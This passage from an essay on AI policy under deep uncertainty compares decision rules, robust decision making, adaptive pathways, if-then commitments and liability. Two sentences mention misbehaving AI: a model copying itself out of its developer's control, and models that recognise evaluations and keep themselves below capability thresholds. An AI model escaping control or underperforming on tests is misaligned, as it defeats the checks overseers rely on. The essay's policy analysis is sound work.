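| Licence now | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Reporting duty with a trigger | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| No rule | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the trigger. So two cautious officials who accept every number in the table and refuse to use probabilities can still choose different policies.

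### An option nobody chooses

Now suppose someone proposes a moratorium on frontier development, with payoffs of 0, 30 and 90. The moratorium would be a disaster if progress is slow, but by far the best policy if progress is fast and comes without warning.

| Policy | Largest regret without the moratorium on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence now | 60 | 60 |
| Reporting duty with a trigger | 30 | 70 |
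| No rule | 60 | 90 |
| Moratorium | – | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the licence is now the best choice. The moratorium has the largest regret of all, so nobody using this rule would choose it, but adding it reverses the order of the licence and the trigger. This happens because the moratorium raises the best achievable payoff in the future without warning from 50 to 90, which increases the trigger's regret there from 30 to 70.

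One can defend this on the grounds that if a moratorium really is possible, 50 was never the best anyone could do. But the trigger and the licence would still produce the same results as before. In practice, a campaigner who wants a licence may get it by putting a moratorium on the agenda. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because under either rule the comparison between two policies depends only on those two.

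### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method that relies less on any one rule. As Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains, robust decision making aims at better decisions rather than better predictions. It has five steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is.
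2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails. Statistical programs help to describe these briefly, for example as "progress is fast and companies hide incidents".
4. They work out what one would have to believe about those conditions to prefer one option to another.
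5. They redesign the options to deal with the failures, and run everything again.

The goal is a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures though it may be best in none.

Lempert illustrates the method with a study of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The options were a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, or neither. In the model, producers throughout the economy chose between energy technologies with imperfect information and learned from one another. The analysts built 1,611 futures from the model's 30 uncertain inputs. Every future had to reproduce the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

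The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two. The combination beat the tax alone except where new technology spread easily without help or climate change did little damage. The analysts reached this conclusion without having to settle which level of emissions was right. They then had a computer search for futures that would overturn the conclusion, using inputs they had not yet examined, and the search found none.

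The redesign step matters most, because maximin and minimax regret only choose from a given list. In the invented table, the trigger does badly in just one future, fast progress without warning. Suppose officials add a precaution that applies from the first day, such as strict protection of model weights, and the payoffs become 72, 68 and 45. The package's worst payoff (45) is the highest of any option's and its largest regret (28) is the smallest, so it would win under both rules even with the moratorium on the list. These numbers are invented too, but finding a better option can clearly be more useful than arguing over the right decision rule.

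### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Adaptive pathways are a related method for decisions that can be made in stages. Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop working, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise. They map possible sequences of measures, showing which later measures each step would keep open or rule out. Finally, they choose the first steps and the signals to watch. A signal is useful only if it comes early enough for them to put the next measure in place before the current one fails.

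London's flood defences are a good example. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that keeps storm tides out of the city. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that engineers designed it to last until 2030. Planners adopted pathways for the period after that because future water levels were deeply uncertain and the costs were high and irreversible. They couldn't wait and see, because a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024).

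The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes a flood-defence plan, first published in 2012, that sets how high the walls must be but allows the date for raising them to change. One measure of failure is how often the Thames Barrier has to close. Above an average of about 50 closures a year, engineers would have too little time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would let more high tides pass safely, so the Barrier could stay open more often. The agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

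The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update changed several decisions. The upstream walls now have to be ready by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency had favoured two options for the Barrier's future, upgrading it or building a new one at Long Reach. It is now considering all the options again, because their costs and benefits were much closer together in a new analysis, and it will choose between them by 2040 instead of 2050.

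The agency brought the decision forward partly because the sea was rising faster and partly because it had learned that planning and approval needed more time. Sea level at Southend rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 mm since 1911, and the agency based its review on the highest of the new official projections. The chosen option must still be working by 2070, so deciding earlier leaves more time for both.

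Nobody can yet say whether London will be safer as a result, and a conventional plan might also have been revised. But the method made revision easy, because the agency could change dates without starting again and had not yet committed itself to a barrier that the new analysis no longer clearly favoured. AI regulators would find this harder, because AI companies hold most of the measurements of their own models and replace those models within months, whereas anyone can read a tide gauge and the sea rises by millimetres a year.

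### What waiting is worth

Delaying a decision has value when it costs little and the delay will bring useful information. Suppose a licensing system costs 30 to set up, and nobody can recover the money. There is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, in which case the system prevents harm of 100. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Setting it up now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20

If a year of research would settle whether the danger is serious, the government could wait and pay only if it needs to, which is worth

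0.5 × (100 − 30) = 35

From this one must subtract any harm that the system would have prevented during the year. If that harm is *h* when the danger is serious, waiting is worth 35 − 0.5*h*, so it is the better choice as long as *h* is below 30. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the danger is serious and *C* is the cost that nobody can recover, waiting beats acting now when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *h*

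The left side is the expected saving from not building something useless, and the right side is the expected harm from being late.

Research also has to finish in time to guide the decision. If a large harm would come in three years and a licensing system takes two years to build, research that takes 18 months would finish six months too late to inform the decision to build it. A government can gain time by doing the slow, inexpensive parts first, such as training inspectors and drafting the law. If fast AI progress would come without warning, a government that waits for a warning delays its response without learning anything.

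The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can never take back.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a certain ability, then its developer will apply certain safeguards or stop. AI companies' safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

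In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that these promises cover too little. Each company deals with one type of hazard at a time and plans mainly for its own decisions about development and release. The frameworks provide little help once prevention has failed. For example, if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but did not go on to improve itself, it is unclear what the cloud companies, the rival developers and the government would each do, and they would have to start working that out during the crisis.

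Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A modest version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha compares this with nuclear safety, where a standard scale for classifying incidents means people don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

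The case for the registry rests partly on experiments with games about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough, although they would all have preferred to cooperate. Mengesha infers that AI companies would cooperate more if they could see one another's plans. This may be true, but the experiments are weak evidence for it, because the players didn't know where the danger began, and a registry would not provide that information.

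Companies also may not keep their promises. Mengesha describes the frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. A promise does little to bind a company that can withdraw it when the condition is about to be met. One possible answer, from the registry, is for companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

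### Scenario tests and RAND's review

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a simpler test. Anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. If nobody can write such a story, the policy is probably no good, but writing one isn't enough to show that the policy would work.

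The project found a flaw in its own plans this way. Its researchers wanted to write a story in which the United States and China agree to pause development, and realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which does not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they recommend doing now. They are also doubtful about relying on legal liability. In their story, a company must either keep using a model it may not control or be overtaken by a Chinese rival that is two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects its choice.

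This kind of test would have been useful in June, because anyone running it would soon have asked how Anthropic was supposed to identify foreign users. It would be less useful for predicting the order. A reader of the proposal objected that some leaders do not follow their incentives consistently.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), advises governments to use forecasts of very capable AI the way military planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its probability. Some investments, such as expertise in testing AI systems, are worthwhile whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, make sense only if it arrives soon. (Language models drafted most of the report's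 text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.)

They also match the timing of a policy to the evidence. Governments should base security measures on what a model can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but governments have to build the means of delivering it years earlier.

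They want governments to reconsider their assumptions when certain events occur, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee, and because AI systems have already passed professional exams and many other once-remarkable milestones without any single one changing policy dramatically. This worry is reasonable, but the record of promised reviews of American regulations suggests that officials can easily satisfy a duty to reconsider without doing anything. A compromise would be to make a modest response automatic, such as a 30-day delay before release, and leave the larger decision to officials.

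None of this AI work tests policies computationally. Mengesha recommends robust decision making and borrows its vocabulary, but doesn't run a model. The AI Futures Project uses a computer model for its timelines, but its scenario tests are stories. Sarma and colleagues use judgement to sort policies into robust and timeline-dependent ones. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, useful for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction. Simulators such as GPS-Bench exist, but apparently nobody has yet simulated rules for frontier AI across thousands of futures to find the conditions under which the rules fail.

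The vocabulary can be useful without the computation, since asking when a policy would fail is a good habit. But calling a policy "robust" suggests that somebody has tested it. The computation would also be harder to trust for AI policy than in the climate study. Analysts there could discard any simulated future that did not reproduce fifty years of data, and there is no comparable record of AI rules and their effects.

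### Who chooses the futures, and who watches the trigger

Whoever picks the scenarios strongly influences the result. If they leave out fast progress without warning, the trigger beats the licence in every remaining future. If they instead split slow progress into five versions (chips run short, investors lose interest and so on) and give every future equal weight, having no rule comes out best, with an average of 73 against 70 for the trigger.

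Mengesha acknowledges that companies might try to keep awkward scenarios out of the registry and that officials might add some to expand their powers, and suggests an independent panel with rotating members. Letting each side add the futures it fears would also help. Neither remedy would reveal a danger that nobody has imagined, and nor would a computer search like the one in the climate study, because it can only vary what is already in the model. The AI Futures Project points out a further problem with written scenarios, which is that people find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

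A trigger can fail even when there is a warning. The payoff of 70 in the table assumes that the trigger always works. Suppose it works with probability *r*, and that the payoff falls to 20 when it doesn't. With all three futures equally likely, the trigger's expected value becomes

(80 + 20 + 50*r* + 20) / 3

which is higher than the licence's 50 only if *r* is above 60%.

Developers can lower *r* by delaying a test, running it badly or keeping a model just below the threshold. Models that recognise when they are being tested may keep themselves below it without anyone asking them to. A trigger based on the share of AI research that AI performs would be especially easy to influence, because developers measure that share themselves. Anthropic puts the share of research and development work that Claude led at 26%. Whether that is about halfway to the 50% in RAND's example depends on what "led"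 and "substantially automated" mean.

A more sensitive trigger produces more false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so about two alarms in three are false. After a few false alarms, companies will press for a less sensitive test, with some justification. False alarms are easier to tolerate if the first response places little burden on companies, such as a second, more careful test.

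Ranking policies by robustness can also hide a value judgement about which results are acceptable. If a payoff of 40 is acceptable, the licence is the most robust policy in the table, since it reaches 40 in all three futures and the trigger does so in only two. If the standard is 60, the trigger still passes in two futures, but the licence passes in only one. Choosing between these standards is a political decision about how good a result society should insist on, not a factual question about AI. Setting the payoffs involves the same kind of decision, because each one combines lives, money and freedom in a single number.

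### The case for using probabilities anyway

Many economists and decision theorists would say that all this effort to avoid probabilities is misguided. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A sensible choice between policies depends on how likely the futures are, as well as on how good or bad they would be.
2. Anyone who chooses a policy therefore acts as if they had probabilities, whether or not they state them.
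3. People can criticise and improve probabilities that are stated, but not ones that stay hidden.
4. Therefore it is better to state them, however rough they are.

The table supports this to some extent. If slow progress and fast progress with warning are equally likely, the licence has a higher expected value than the trigger only when the chance of fast progress without warning is above about 45%. An official who insists on the licence should be willing to defend a probability that high, or explain why expected value is the wrong standard. Maximin can also lead to choices that are hard to defend. If the chance of fast progress without warning were 1%, and the rest were split evenly, the trigger's expected value would be 74 and the licence's 50, but an official using maximin would still choose the licence. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds doesn't avoid probabilities either,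 because it amounts to treating every future as equally likely.

Defenders of robust methods can reply that a single set of probabilities implies more knowledge than anyone has. These probabilities would mostly describe AI progress, where forecasters have done worst. When a catastrophe is possible, the result may also depend almost entirely on a guess about its probability. If having no rule led to a payoff of −10,000 instead of 0 in the future without warning, a 1% chance of that future would lower the expected value of having no rule by 100 points, the full range of payoffs in the original table. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the innovations that precaution prevents are hard to count.

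The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the fourth step of robust decision making, analysts ask what one would have to believe to prefer each option, and they can answer with a range of probabilities. If every probability that informed people defend leads to the same policy, they can stop arguing about the probability. If their probabilities fall on both sides of a threshold where the best policy changes, such as the 20% or 67% in the table, that probability is the one worth researching. Using forecasts this way seems better than ignoring them or trusting a single estimate, though someone still has to decide whose probabilities count as informed.

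### Paying for harm instead of preventing it

A different response to weak forecasts is to stop trying to prevent harms that nobody can foresee. This is the position of Bronwyn Howell in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues:

1. Current AI rules rely on risk management, which requires people to identify the possible harms in advance.
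2. Generative AI is complex and keeps changing, and people use it in societies that are also complex, so many of its harms cannot be known in advance.
3. Rules based on risk management cannot prevent those harms, but they can discourage useful development.
4. Therefore governments should accept that some harm will occur, write rules for particular uses, and concentrate on arrangements such as insurance that put things right afterwards.

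The argument works well for many ordinary harms. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, a court can identify the victim and award compensation even if nobody predicted the error. Developers who might have to pay also have a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of.

Liability works much less well for very large harms. A company worth €10 billion that causes €100 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. If the chance of such an accident is 1%, the expected damage is €1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only €100 million, so it will take too little care. Nobody can compensate people who have died in a pandemic, and it may be impossible to prove which model helped to cause the pandemic.

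Compulsory insurance would deal with the company's limited wealth, but an insurer needs some idea of the probabilities to set a price. For full cover of that €100 billion, the fair premium is €1 billion a year if the annual chance is 1%, and €100 million if it is 0.1%. Howell assumes these probabilities are unknown. Insurers could start with low limits and adjust their prices as claims come in, but this would again work better for small, frequent harms than for rare disasters.

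A government can require protection against the theft of a dangerous model's weights without a complete list of everything else that might go wrong. Howell is right that no rule can target a harm nobody has thought of, but people have already thought of some of the worst ones, including this one.
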